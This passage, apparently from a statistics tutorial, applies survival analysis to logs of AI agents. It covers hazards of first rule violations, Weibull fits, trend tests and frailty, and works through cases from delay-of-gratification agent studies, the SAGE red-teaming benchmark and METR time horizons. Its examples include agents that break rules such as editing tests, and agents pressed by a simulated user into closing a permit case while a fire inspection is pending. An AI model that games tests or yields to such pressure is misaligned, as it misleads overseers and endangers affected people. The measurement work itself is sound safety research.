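Ĥ(t) = ĥ(1) + ĥ(2) + … + ĥ(t)

If the hazard is flat, the cumulative hazard grows by about the same amount at each step, so its plot follows a straight line. Lindqvist's (2021) lecture slides on survival analysis give the general rule that the plot bends upwards if the hazard rises and levels off if it falls.

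For the coding agent, Ĥ is 0.10 after step 10, 0.21 after step 35, 0.35 after step 55, 0.55 after step 75 and 0.80 after step 90. It rises by 0.21 in the first 50 steps and by 0.59 in the next 50, so the line bends upwards.

The plot is a staircase whose first step is 1/10 high and whose last is 1/4. That difference alone is not evidence of a rising hazard. A smaller risk set makes each step taller but violations rarer, and under a flat hazard the two effects cancel out on average. The slope over a stretch of the run is better evidence, though it can also mislead in a small sample. *The Nelson-Aalen Estimator*, an online demonstration, draws random samples from a flat hazard, and the staircase approaches a straight line only as the sample grows.

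Another way to see how the hazard changes over a run is to split the run into bins and divide the number of violations in each bin by the steps of exposure in that bin. Kaplan and Meier describe this ratio as the maximum-likelihood estimate of the hazard if the hazard is constant within the bin.

| Steps | First violations | Steps of exposure | Hazard per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1 | 235 | 0.43% |
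| 26–50 | 1 | 200 | 0.50% |
| 51–75 | 2 | 140 | 1.43% |
| 76–100 | 1 | 90 | 1.11% |

The hazard, violations divided by exposure, rises over the run, but the violation counts alone look almost level because exposure shrinks by more than half. A histogram of violation times published without exposure counts can therefore hide a rising hazard.

These rates are also sensitive to small changes in the data. If Run 6 had broken the rule one step later, at step 76, the hazard would have halved to 0.71% in the third bin and doubled to 2.2% in the fourth. Wider bins give steadier rates but show less detail. With two bins, the hazard is 0.46% in the first half of the budget (2 violations in 435 steps) and 1.30% in the second (3 in 230).

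That is nearly a threefold rise, but it is based on only five violations. If the hazard were flat, each violation would have about a 35% chance of falling in the second half, because that half contains 35% of the exposure. Three or more of the five would fall there about 23% of the time. The data are weak evidence of a rising hazard, far from enough to establish it, and the formal trend tests in the next section cannot add much with so few events.

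### Comparing groups of runs

A developer may also want to know whether a new instruction or model lowers the hazard. The log-rank test is the standard way to compare survival curves between groups. At each step with a violation, the analyst works out how many violations each group would have on average if both had the same hazard. If six runs from one group and four from the other are at risk and one run breaks the rule, the expected counts are 0.6 and 0.4. Adding these up over all steps gives an expected total E for each group, to set against the observed total O:

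χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For two groups, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) applies the logrank test to a trial of 164 lung cancer patients. Among patients given both radiotherapy and chemotherapy, 54 relapsed, compared with 70.6 expected. Among those given radiotherapy alone, 70 relapsed, compared with 53.4 expected. The test statistic is 9.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Dividing the first group's ratio of observed to expected relapses by the second's gives a hazard ratio of 0.58, so the combined treatment reduced the hazard of relapse by about 42%.

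The log-rank test works best when one group has the higher hazard throughout, and it can entirely miss a difference in the hazard's shape. Agents A and B from the first section both break the rule in 10% of 100-step runs, but A's hazard is flat and B's rises. A has more violations than expected early on and fewer later, and these differences almost cancel out. Even with 10,000 runs of each agent, the test would probably not detect the difference, although B is far more likely to break the rule in a 400-step run.

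The restricted mean survival time picks up some of what the test misses. It is the average number of steps before the first violation, counting every run that reaches a chosen limit as having lasted exactly that long. It equals the area under the survival curve up to the limit. For the ten coding runs and a limit of 100 steps, the area is

10 × 1 + 25 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.686 + 15 × 0.549 + 10 × 0.411 = 74.6 steps

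Kaplan and Meier advise reporting the survival probability at the limit, here 0.411, alongside the value of 74.6. The curve treats clean finishes as censoring, so 74.6 applies to an agent that could not finish early.

The restricted mean separates agent A (95.0 steps) from agent B (96.6 steps). B's mean is higher because its violations come later, but its risk grows faster than A's beyond the limit. The restricted mean is therefore a poor guide to runs longer than those tested, although it summarises runs up to that length fairly.

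### The delayed-gratification studies

The largest published use of these methods on agents is the 20-step marshmallow experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, with 84,540 runs across eight models. The researchers tested every combination of several conditions. The prompt could give the agent an age and a craving for sweets, show it what other agents had chosen, and require it to question itself before deciding.

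The event here is claiming the small reward early. The instructions explicitly allow the agent to claim it at any step, so the hazards measure impatience rather than disobedience of a safety rule. Mainly the method carries over to studying violations.

The paper reports that 17.6% of runs made an early claim, but its count of 14,025 claims works out at 16.6%, so the published figure may be an average over experimental conditions rather than over runs. At the first step, 6.2% of runs made a claim. If the survival curve ends at 82.4%, the hazard over the other 19 steps averaged about 0.7% per step, roughly a ninth of its initial level. The late part of this pooled curve is well supported, unlike the tail of the coding data, because more than four in five runs were still at risk at the end.

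The pooled curve hides the three shapes mentioned in the first section. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had a low, nearly flat hazard, while DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike. Devstral Small and Llama 3.1 8B had two peaks, the second of which began around step 14.

The paper applies some of the labels loosely. It lists Qwen3-235B as near-flat in one table and as an early-spike model in an appendix. Of the 13,780 claims whose stated reasons the researchers could classify, only 15 came from GPT-4o-mini. That is less than one per step, which shows that its hazard was low but is hardly enough evidence that it was flat.

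The early spike also depends heavily on the prompts. Removing the assigned ages and cravings made the spike smaller and the hazard flatter. A hazard shape therefore describes a model in a particular setting. Pooling settings with different levels of risk can by itself change the shape of the curve, as a later section discusses.

The same team's smaller study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran 19,200 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. Agents claimed in 24.1% of runs, including 12.5% at the first step. In a discrete-time hazard regression, being unable to see other agents' choices lowered the odds of claiming at each step by 22%. The effect was close to zero in the eight-model study, so it may be specific to Flash-Lite. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds by 42% in the smaller study and 10% in the larger one.

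Bogdanov and colleagues report a median time to claiming of about 17 steps. This figure appears in both papers and does not fit the curves. The median is the step at which a survival curve falls to 50%, which is step 90 for the coding agent. A curve that ends at 82% after 20 steps has no median within those steps.

The 17 steps cannot be the median among agents that claimed either, although the paper describes it that way. The restricted mean over all runs was 16.47 steps. Runs without a claim contribute at least 15.7 steps to that mean, even if each counts as only 19 steps, so runs with a claim averaged less than five steps. If half of the runs with a claim had lasted 17 steps or more, their average would be at least 8.5. The smaller study reports a median of 14.8 steps, even though more than half of all claims came at the first step.

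Both figures may be averages of medians from separate experimental conditions, with runs that never claimed counted as if they had claimed at the final step. The eight-model paper does label one table of medians as means across conditions. When a survival curve stays above 50%, the median is usually reported as "not reached".

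## Fitting a Weibull shape and testing for a trend

In the ten coding runs, the hazard was nearly three times as high in the second half of the budget as in the first, but that comparison depends on five violations and on where the bins begin and end. A Weibull model replaces the bins with a smooth curve and expresses the trend as a single number, the shape k. The interval around k shows which trends are inconsistent with the logs.

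### The Weibull model

The model has the survival function

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

and the hazard

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)ᵏ⁻¹

The scale λ is the step by which 63% of runs would have a violation if none could finish early, whatever the value of k. The shape k enters the hazard through the exponent k − 1, so the hazard falls if k is below 1, stays flat if k equals 1 and rises if k is above 1.

NIST writes the Weibull shape parameter as gamma and the scale parameter as alpha, and warns that some software uses alpha for the shape. Other authors write the shape as beta or kappa.

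Engineers attach a physical meaning to the shape k. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) links a k below 1 to early drive failures and a k above 1 to wear. An agent that misreads its instructions from the start might produce a k below 1, and one that loses track of a rule as its context fills might produce a k above 1. But k describes only the timing of failures, and other causes can produce the same timing.

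According to NIST, if a system fails as soon as any one of its many similar parts fails, its lifetime theoretically approaches a Weibull distribution as the number of parts grows. Nobody has shown that agents break rules in this way, so for agent logs the Weibull model is a convenient approximation that needs checking.

### What k means in numbers of violations

The cumulative hazard up to step t is (t/λ)ᵏ, so doubling the length of a run multiplies it by 2ᵏ. The second half of the run therefore adds 2ᵏ − 1 times as much hazard as the first half. If the risk is low and every run has the same length, the second half also contains about 2ᵏ − 1 times as many first violations.

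| k | Hazard at step 100 compared with step 50 | First violations in the second half for each one in the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 0.4 |
| 1 | Equal | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 times | 3 |
| 3 | 4 times | 7 |

Agent B from the first section, whose hazard was proportional to the step number, has k = 2. About three quarters of its violations in a 100-step run come after step 50.

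The shortcut fails when many runs drop out. The coding runs had two violations in the first half of the budget and three in the second, and solving 2ᵏ − 1 = 3/2 gives k = 1.3. That is too low because only 35% of the exposure was in the second half, which the full fit takes into account.

### The likelihood and the equation for k

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of k and λ that make the observed runs most probable. A run that reached step t without a violation contributes a factor of S(t) to the likelihood. A run with a violation at step t contributes h(t) × S(t), the probability density of reaching step t without a violation and then having one. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, derives the general version by dividing time into tiny intervals and multiplying the probabilities of what happened in each.

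With d violations among all the runs, the log of the product is

ℓ = d ln k − d k ln λ + (k − 1) Σ ln tᵢ (violations only) − Σ (tᵢ/λ)ᵏ (all runs)

Clean finishes count as censored here, because the model describes only the violation hazard.

For any given k, the best scale satisfies λᵏ = Σ tᵢᵏ / d. Substituting this into the log-likelihood and setting its slope to zero leaves one equation with one unknown:

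1/k + (mean of ln tᵢ over the violations) = Σ tᵢᵏ ln tᵢ / Σ tᵢᵏ

The sums on the right cover all runs. The equation can't be solved for k algebraically, so a computer tries values until the two sides agree. The software used in *Parametric inference for the average hazard approach in time-to-event analysis* (2026) searches over ln k and ln λ, which keeps both parameters positive, and calculates standard errors from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If the peak is sharp, nearby values of k fit much worse, so the standard error is small.

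### Fitting the ten coding runs

The violations came at steps 10, 35, 55, 75 and 90, and the mean of their logarithms is 3.74. Both sides of the equation equal 4.39 when k = 1.53, so the estimated shape is 1.53, and the estimated scale is 111 steps. The fitted hazard rises from about 0.4% per step at step 10 to 1.3% at step 100. The fitted survival probability at step 100 is 0.42, close to the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 0.41.

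The 95% interval for k, calculated on the log scale, runs from 0.7 to 3.3. In a low-risk test with equal exposure, the lower limit would mean 0.6 violations in the second half for every one in the first half, and the upper limit would mean nearly 9.

A likelihood-ratio test compares the best Weibull fit with the best flat-hazard fit. Estimating k instead of fixing it at 1 raises the log-likelihood by 0.48. Under a flat hazard, twice this gain roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the value of 0.97 gives p = 0.33. If the hazard were flat, about a third of such data sets would show a gain at least this large. The estimate suggests a rising hazard, but the runs don't rule out a flat or falling one.

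The uncertainty matters most when a developer extrapolates. Each row below uses the scale that best fits the ten runs for the given k and assumes that runs cannot finish early.

| k | Chance of 200 steps without a violation |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 1.53 | 8% |
| 3.3 | Less than 0.01% |

One early violation can reverse the estimated trend. If the violation at step 10 in Run 1 had occurred at step 1 instead, k would be 0.94. The equation uses the logarithm of each violation time, and on a log scale steps 1 and 10 are as far apart as steps 10 and 100. A labelling error of a few steps can therefore distort the estimate more near the start of a run than near the end.

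Estimating k from a plot is sensitive in the same way. Under a Weibull model, the logarithm of the cumulative hazard plotted against the logarithm of the step is a straight line with slope k. A least-squares line through the coding agent's five points has a slope of 0.91, and leaving out the first point raises it to 1.39. NIST advises paying less attention to the first few points on such plots, because they vary most.

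NIST's handbook also works through an example of ten machine parts with six failures, which resembles the coding data. The slope is 1.27, and NIST concludes that it is difficult to choose between a flat hazard and a Weibull one with a sample this small.

### The discrete version for step counts

The formulas above treat time as continuous, but a log records only the step at which the agent broke the rule. The discrete version keeps the same survival function and reads it at whole steps. A run with a violation at step t then contributes S(t − 1) − S(t), the probability of passing step t − 1 cleanly but not step t. The hazard becomes

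h(t) = 1 − exp(−(tᵏ − (t − 1)ᵏ) / λᵏ)

This is always a proper probability, unlike the continuous hazard, which grows without limit as t approaches zero when k is below 1.

For the ten coding runs, the discrete fit gives k = 1.50, with an interval still from about 0.7 to 3.3 and a p-value of 0.35. The discrete fit in effect moves each violation back by half a step, which makes little difference at step 10 and almost none at step 90. In conversations of four or eight turns, the discrete fit is safer because half a turn is a large part of the run.

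An analyst whose data has one row per step can get nearly the same answer by fitting a binary regression in standard software. The regression uses a complementary log-log link, ln(−ln(1 − h)), with the logarithm of the step number as a predictor. The coefficient on that predictor is approximately k − 1.

### Testing for a trend without fitting a curve

The Laplace test asks only whether violations come later or earlier than a flat hazard would put them. Reliability engineers apply it to a machine that they repair after each failure. If failures come at a flat rate during a window of length τ, then n failures fall in the window like n points placed at random, and their average position should be near the middle. The test statistic is

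z = (Σ tᵢ/τ − n/2) / √(n/12)

A value above 1.96 indicates a rising rate and one below −1.96 a falling rate, at the 5% level.

The trend test needs an adjustment for first violations because the number of runs at risk shrinks. Lindqvist describes a version for several machines that uses the total exposure accumulated so far instead of elapsed time. In the coding data, ten runs each spend ten steps at risk before the first violation, giving 100 steps of exposure out of 665.

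| Violation at step | Total exposure so far | Share of 665 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 35 | 325 | 0.49 |
| 55 | 470 | 0.71 |
| 75 | 575 | 0.86 |
| 90 | 635 | 0.95 |

The shares average 0.63 instead of 0.5, which gives z = 1.03 and p = 0.30. Both figures are approximate because there are so few violations, but they agree with the Weibull test.

The Military Handbook test is similar to the Laplace test but averages the logarithms of the positions. According to Lindqvist, the Laplace test is best when the rate grows or shrinks by a fixed percentage per unit of time, and the Military Handbook test is best when the rate is proportional to a power of time, as a Weibull hazard is. For the coding runs, the Military Handbook test gives p = 0.42.

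The choice between the Laplace test and the Military Handbook test can decide the result. NIST describes a prototype that failed ten times in 1,500 hours while engineers fixed the causes. Three of the failures came in the first 43 hours, and NIST's plots all show an improving trend. The Laplace test gives p = 0.18 on these times, while the Military Handbook test, which gives more weight to very early failures, gives p = 0.02. An analyst who runs both and reports the smaller p-value will find false trends too often, so the analyst has to choose the test before seeing the data.

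These tests can also mistake bursts of failures for a trend when one machine fails repeatedly. The Lewis–Robinson test corrects for this by dividing the Laplace statistic by a measure of how much the gaps between failures vary. *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (2018) compared trend tests in simulations. This type of test detected steady trends best, and a generalised Laplace test came close with 25 machines. Each run has at most one first violation, so bursts within a run cannot affect an analysis of first violations.

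The standard model for repeated failures with a trend is the power-law process, whose failure rate has the same formula as the Weibull hazard. Some texts call it a Weibull process because the time to its first failure follows a Weibull distribution, but NIST advises against the name. In a power-law process, time is still measured from the start after a failure, whereas a Weibull lifetime ends at the failure.

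### When one k misreads the hazard

A Weibull hazard can only move in one direction over time, so it fits some agents poorly. In the marshmallow experiment, for example, Devstral Small and Llama 3.1 8B each had two separate periods of high risk.

Suppose an agent's hazard of committing a violation is 0.2% per step for the first 10 steps, while it works out the rules, then 0.02% for the next 70 steps and 0.25% for the last 20. About 8% of 100-step runs will contain a violation. With a very large number of runs, the Weibull estimate is k = 0.98, close to the value of 1 that indicates a constant hazard, although the true hazard varies more than tenfold. This happens because the early spike lowers k by almost as much as the late rise increases it.

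Under that fit, the risk over the next 100 steps is about 8%. If the late hazard of 0.25% per step continues, the risk is 22%.

The Laplace test would detect the late rise here. The violations fall on average about 62% of the way through the exposure, and with 100 violations z would be around 4. But the test would not reveal the early spike, and a different mixture of spike and rise could cancel out in it too. Lindqvist mentions a test based on the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the whole distribution of positions with a uniform one and so can detect several kinds of trend.

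A plot of the cumulative hazard would show this problem immediately, so every fitted k should come with one. If the curve bends upward in some places and downward in others, the analyst needs a more flexible model.

#### Piecewise-constant hazards

The simplest alternative is the piecewise-constant hazard, which gives each stretch of the run its own constant rate. This is the binned hazard from the previous section, used as a formal model. It suits hazards with spikes or sudden changes. For instance, Lindqvist finds that the rate of valve-seat replacements in 41 diesel engines was fairly constant for the first 550 days and increased after that. Two constant rates would approximate this better than a single power of time.

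For the ten coding runs, splitting the budget at step 50 and comparing the fit with a single flat rate gives p = 0.25. The ratio of the two rates is 2.8 (95% interval about 0.5 to 17). The analyst has to fix the cut points in advance, because the rates depend heavily on them. With only a few violations, the data can support at most two or three pieces.

#### Log-logistic hazards

The log-logistic hazard is useful when the risk may rise and then fall, as it might if an agent is tempted mainly while it is stuck. Its formula is the Weibull hazard with an extra divisor:

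h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)ᵏ⁻¹ / (1 + (t/λ)ᵏ)

If k is 1 or less, the log-logistic hazard falls throughout. If k is above 1, it rises to a peak at step λ(k − 1)^(1/k) and then declines. A k of 1.5 therefore means that the hazard keeps rising in the Weibull model, but rises and then falls in the log-logistic model.

The extra divisor equals 1/S(t), so it stays close to 1 while few runs have had a violation. If 95% of runs still have no violation at the end of the budget, Weibull and log-logistic hazards with the same k and λ differ by at most 5%. Both models then fit almost equally well, although they can give very different forecasts for longer runs.

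Even where most runs fail, the usual measures of fit may not show which hazard shape is correct. *Time-To-Inconsistency* fitted both models to conversations in which users pressed a language model to abandon a correct answer. Both scored 0.874 on the concordance index, which measures how well a model ranks conversations by how soon they fail. A model with the wrong hazard shape can still rank them correctly. The Weibull model did slightly better on a measure that also reflects the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, with an error of 0.180 against 0.187.

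A Weibull model can fit a falling hazard as well as a rising one, so the good fit of these models does not show that the risk accelerates over the conversation, although the paper interprets it that way. Showing acceleration would require an estimate of k clearly above 1, and the paper does not report k.

#### Spline hazards

A spline joins several short curves into a smooth line and can follow almost any hazard. It is the best choice for a large set of logs when the analyst has no particular shape in mind. Estimating each additional curve requires more violations, so with only five a spline would mostly fit noise. The line is also least reliable at the end of the budget, where a developer is most likely to extrapolate.

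### A published case with two turn budgets

It is tempting to read a hazard shape from violation rates under two different budgets, and a recent benchmark shows what can go wrong.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts agents under pressure from an automated attacker that plays an impatient user. In one scenario, the attacker urges an agent that handles building permits to close a case while a fire inspection is pending. The main evaluation allowed four turns, each with one message from the attacker and one response from the agent. To check for failures after the fourth turn, the researchers ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten.

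A language model judge rated 78 of 180 runs unsafe (43.3%) when runs had four turns, and 89 of 180 (49.4%) when they had ten. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.035, which implies that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and 6 from unsafe to safe. A longer run cannot undo a violation, so those 6 reflect chance differences between separate runs or inconsistent judging.

If every run used its whole budget, the survival probability after four turns would be 0.567, which corresponds to a flat hazard of 13.2% per turn. At that rate, the survival probability after ten turns would be 0.567^(10/4), or 0.24, so 76% of the longer runs would be unsafe. Only 49.4% were, which under the same assumption puts the average hazard after turn four at 1.9% per turn. A Weibull curve through the two points has k = 0.2, so the hazard falls steeply even though the total risk rises with the budget.

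But the runs did not all use their whole budget. Jia and colleagues explain that the budget is a maximum and that a run may end earlier at a natural stopping point, such as the agent's final answer. Those runs left the risk set, and a larger budget could not make them unsafe. Suppose that at each turn a run has a flat 20% chance of a violation and a flat 20% chance of ending safely. The cumulative incidence is then

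0.5 × (1 − 0.6ᵗ)

| | Unsafe within 4 turns | Unsafe within 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Flat hazard, no early endings | 43.3% | 75.8% |
| Flat hazard, with early endings | 43.5% | 49.7% |

Fewer violations occurred after turn four than a flat hazard would produce if every run continued, but a flat hazard reproduces both results almost exactly when runs can end early. The totals therefore do not show that the hazard falls.

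Even with no early endings, two points could not test the Weibull model. It has two parameters, so some Weibull curve passes through any two increasing points, and testing the fit requires at least a third. The two rates also pool five target models and 16 types of risk. Differences among those can make a pooled hazard fall even when no individual hazard does, as the next section explains.

The results varied by type of risk. In scenarios designed to let small errors accumulate over many steps, unsafe runs rose from 22 to 28 out of 35. In scenarios about drifting from the original goal, the count was 22 out of 35 under both budgets. A flat hazard without early endings predicts 32 out of 35 for each type. Even the first type falls short of that, but early endings could again explain the gap.

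The researchers examined 170 unsafe runs from the main evaluation and found that the first unsafe behaviour came in the first two turns in 93 of them (55%). A Weibull hazard with k = 0.2 would put 90% of failures in those two turns. A flat hazard would put 57% there if no runs ended safely before turn four, and 74% with the safe endings assumed in the table. The 170 runs are not representative, since 50 come from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They are still evidence against a hazard that falls as steeply as the two totals seemed to imply, and they suggest that safe endings were less common in the first turns than the 20% assumed above.

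## Separating a changing hazard from differences between tasks

The Weibull fits so far assumed that all runs share one hazard. But a test suite contains many tasks, and an agent may have far more reason to edit the tests of one program than of another. Pooling runs from different tasks changes the shape of the estimated hazard, even if the hazard within each run is constant.

### How a mixture bends the hazard

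Suppose half the tasks in a suite have a constant hazard of 0.1% per step and the other half have a constant hazard of 5%, with equally many runs on each. At step 1, the pooled hazard is the average of the two, 2.55%. Runs on the risky tasks leave the risk set much faster. After 50 steps, 95% of runs on the safe tasks are still free of violations, compared with 8% of runs on the risky ones, and the pooled hazard has fallen to about 0.47%.

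| Step | Share of the risk set on risky tasks | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.55% |
| 11 | 38% | 1.95% |
| 26 | 22% | 1.19% |
| 51 | 7% | 0.47% |
| 101 | 0.7% | 0.13% |

If π(t) is the share of the risk set on risky tasks at step t, the pooled hazard is

h(t) = π(t) × 5% + (1 − π(t)) × 0.1%

and only π(t) changes. With a very large number of these runs and a budget of 100 steps, a Weibull fit gives a k of about 0.6. An analyst could take this to mean that the agent becomes safer the longer it works, which is not true of a single run.

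*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners. The rate at which they reoffend falls with time since release, but each person's risk may be constant. Some may have reformed while others have not, and those who have not soon return to prison, so reformed people make up a growing share of those still free.

A mixture of tasks can also hide a real rise in the hazard. Suppose the hazard is zero in half the tasks, and in the other half it starts at 0.1% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step, reaching 10% at step 100. The pooled hazard peaks at about 1.25% near step 40 and falls to 0.06% by step 100, because nearly all runs on the tasks with a rising hazard have already had the event.

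If runs leave the risk set only by committing a violation or reaching a shared step budget, pooling tasks whose hazards are all flat or falling cannot produce a rising hazard. A clear rise in the pooled hazard then means that the hazard rises in at least some tasks.

The condition fails when agents finish early. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the violation hazard is constant at 0.1% per step for easy tasks and 1% for hard ones. Agents have a 5% chance of finishing an easy task cleanly at each step and never finish a hard task within the budget. The pooled hazard then rises from 0.55% at step 1 to 0.90% at step 51, because most of the tasks still running are hard. Agents probably finish easy tasks sooner in practice, so a rising pooled hazard also needs to be checked for differences between tasks.

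A developer can use the pooled curve as it is to predict how many new runs on the same mix of tasks will contain a violation. But the curve can mislead a developer who wants to change how the agent works, for example by splitting long runs into short ones. If the hazard really fell within each run, splitting would increase the risk, because every fresh start would return the agent to its most dangerous steps. In the first example above, splitting would make no difference.

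Differences between tasks can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a new instruction halves the hazard on risky tasks, from 5% to 2.5%, and has no effect on safe ones. At step 1, the pooled hazard is 1.30% with the instruction and 2.55% without it. At step 51, it is 0.65% with the instruction and 0.47% without it, because more of the risky runs in the instruction group have survived to that point. The instruction seems to lose its benefit and then become harmful, although it halves the hazard on risky tasks at every step. As Vaupel and Yashin point out, random assignment does not prevent this, because the groups are alike only at the start.

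### Frailty

Statisticians describe such differences with a frailty, an unobserved multiplier Z on the hazard:

h(t | Z) = Z × h₀(t)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard of a task with Z = 1. A task with Z = 3 has three times that hazard at every step. High-frailty runs leave the risk set early, so the average frailty of the remaining runs falls over time. If Z follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance v, a common choice because it keeps the algebra simple, the pooled hazard in continuous time is

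h(t) = h₀(t) / (1 + v × H₀(t))

where H₀(t) is the cumulative hazard of a task with Z = 1. The divisor grows as the risk accumulates, and it grows faster the more the tasks differ.

If v = 1 and h₀ is a Weibull hazard, this is the log-logistic hazard from the previous section. A pooled hazard that rises and then falls could therefore come either from an agent that is tempted mainly while it is stuck, or from large differences between tasks when the hazard keeps rising within every task.

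With one run per task, we cannot tell from the data whether the hazard changes over time or the tasks differ. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* makes a similar point about medical studies. When every unit has a single event time, a treatment effect that changes over time and a constant effect combined with frailty can fit the data equally well.

### The dispute over METR's time horizons

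The best-known argument about the shape of an agent's hazard concerns failing at tasks, not breaking rules. It uses data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how the data are collected. Software engineers typically attempt each task about four times, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts to get the task's human time. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the latest release, METR had too few valid attempts and used a time given by an expert instead. Agents then attempt each task several times, and a scoring program records whether each run succeeded.

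METR plots an agent's success rate against the time that tasks take humans, and reads off the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. The curve slopes downwards like a survival curve, but its points are different tasks, and the data do not record the step at which a run went wrong. An agent that failed a four-hour task may have made the fatal mistake at its second step or its last.

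Ord found in 2025 that a constant hazard per minute of human time fit the data about as well as METR's curve. A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 and 59 minutes respectively, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged close enough given the noise.

People's success rates didn't fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so under a constant hazard they would have succeeded 0.4% of the time. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different ability. A footnote added that mixing easy and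 hard tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. According to Zhao, the shape parameter k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. Less than two weeks later, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant hazard was probably wrong. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a Weibull curve has an extra parameter and so always fits at least as well as a constant hazard.

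The change matters most at high reliability. If an agent's 50% horizon is one hour, its 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. The data contain too little information about very high success rates to choose between the two curves.

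Ord's new position is reasonable as a description of these curves, but the problem in the footnote applies if it is read as a claim about what happens while an agent works. The 2026 post does not discuss this problem. The two-group example above also gave a k of about 0.6, even though every task had a constant hazard.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. METR's 30-minute tasks are probably not much harder for AI than its 2-minute ones. Reading the result as a survival curve would imply that an agent almost never fails between minute 2 and minute 30, which is much less likely.

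### A lower bound on the within-task shape

In November 2026 Zhao worked out which values of k are consistent with such a curve. In the model, each task has a frailty and a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, and the spread of frailties is the same for short and long tasks. Mixing tasks can make the pooled curve flatter than the curves within tasks, but never steeper. If the pooled curve is Weibull with shape 0.6, k can therefore be 0.6, 1 or 3, but not 0.4. The same holds for log-logistic curves.

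This bound is one-sided, and more data of the same kind would not tighten it. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

METR's log-logistic curve is compatible with a constant hazard in every task if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the ratio is higher, the hazard must rise within tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls almost exactly on the boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

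### What repeated runs can show

Running the same task more than once gives information about how much tasks differ, which the overall success rate does not. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs on 100 tasks that each take a human an hour. If it has a 50% chance on every run of every task, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. That figure rises to 50% if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

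METR's data are much closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of model–task pairs. According to Zhao, they would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent.

Zhao turns this agreement between runs into an estimate of k. For a task with frailty Z and length t, the probability of success is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)ᵏ)

where s sets the time scale. If two runs of the task are independent, the probability that both succeed is

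p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)ᵏ)

The 2 can move inside the bracket, because 2 × (t/s)ᵏ equals (2^(1/k) × t/s)ᵏ. Two successes on a task of length t are therefore exactly as likely as one success on an equally frail task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This is true for every value of Z, so it is also true on average over all tasks:

(probability that both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

where S is the ordinary single-run curve. On an axis that shows the logarithm of time to base 2, multiplying by 2^(1/k) moves a point 1/k units to the right. The curve for two successes is thus the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k.

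With a constant hazard the shift is 1, because doing a task twice is as risky as doing one task of twice the length. The shift is less than 1 with a rising hazard, because two short runs are safer than one long run of the same total length, and more than 1 with a falling hazard. For example, if an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for one success and 40 minutes for two, the ratio is 1.5 and the shift is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58, so k is 1/0.58, or about 1.7.

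To apply this, Zhao first fits METR's curve to the success rate on each task. Zhao then calculates, for each task, the share of all pairs of runs in which both runs succeeded. For example, four runs make six pairs, and if three of the runs succeeded, both runs succeeded in three of the pairs, or 50%. Finally, Zhao shifts the fitted curve sideways, without changing its slope, until it matches these shares. The distance it moves is the estimate of 1/k.

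### Results for both METR releases

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data releases, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore give no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, but they don't rule it out.

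For frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the estimates suggest a rising hazard. The median 1/k is 0.39 in TH1.0 (k of about 2.6) and 0.52 in TH1.1 (k of about 1.9). The table shows how many frontier models had an interval entirely below 1.

| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
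| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
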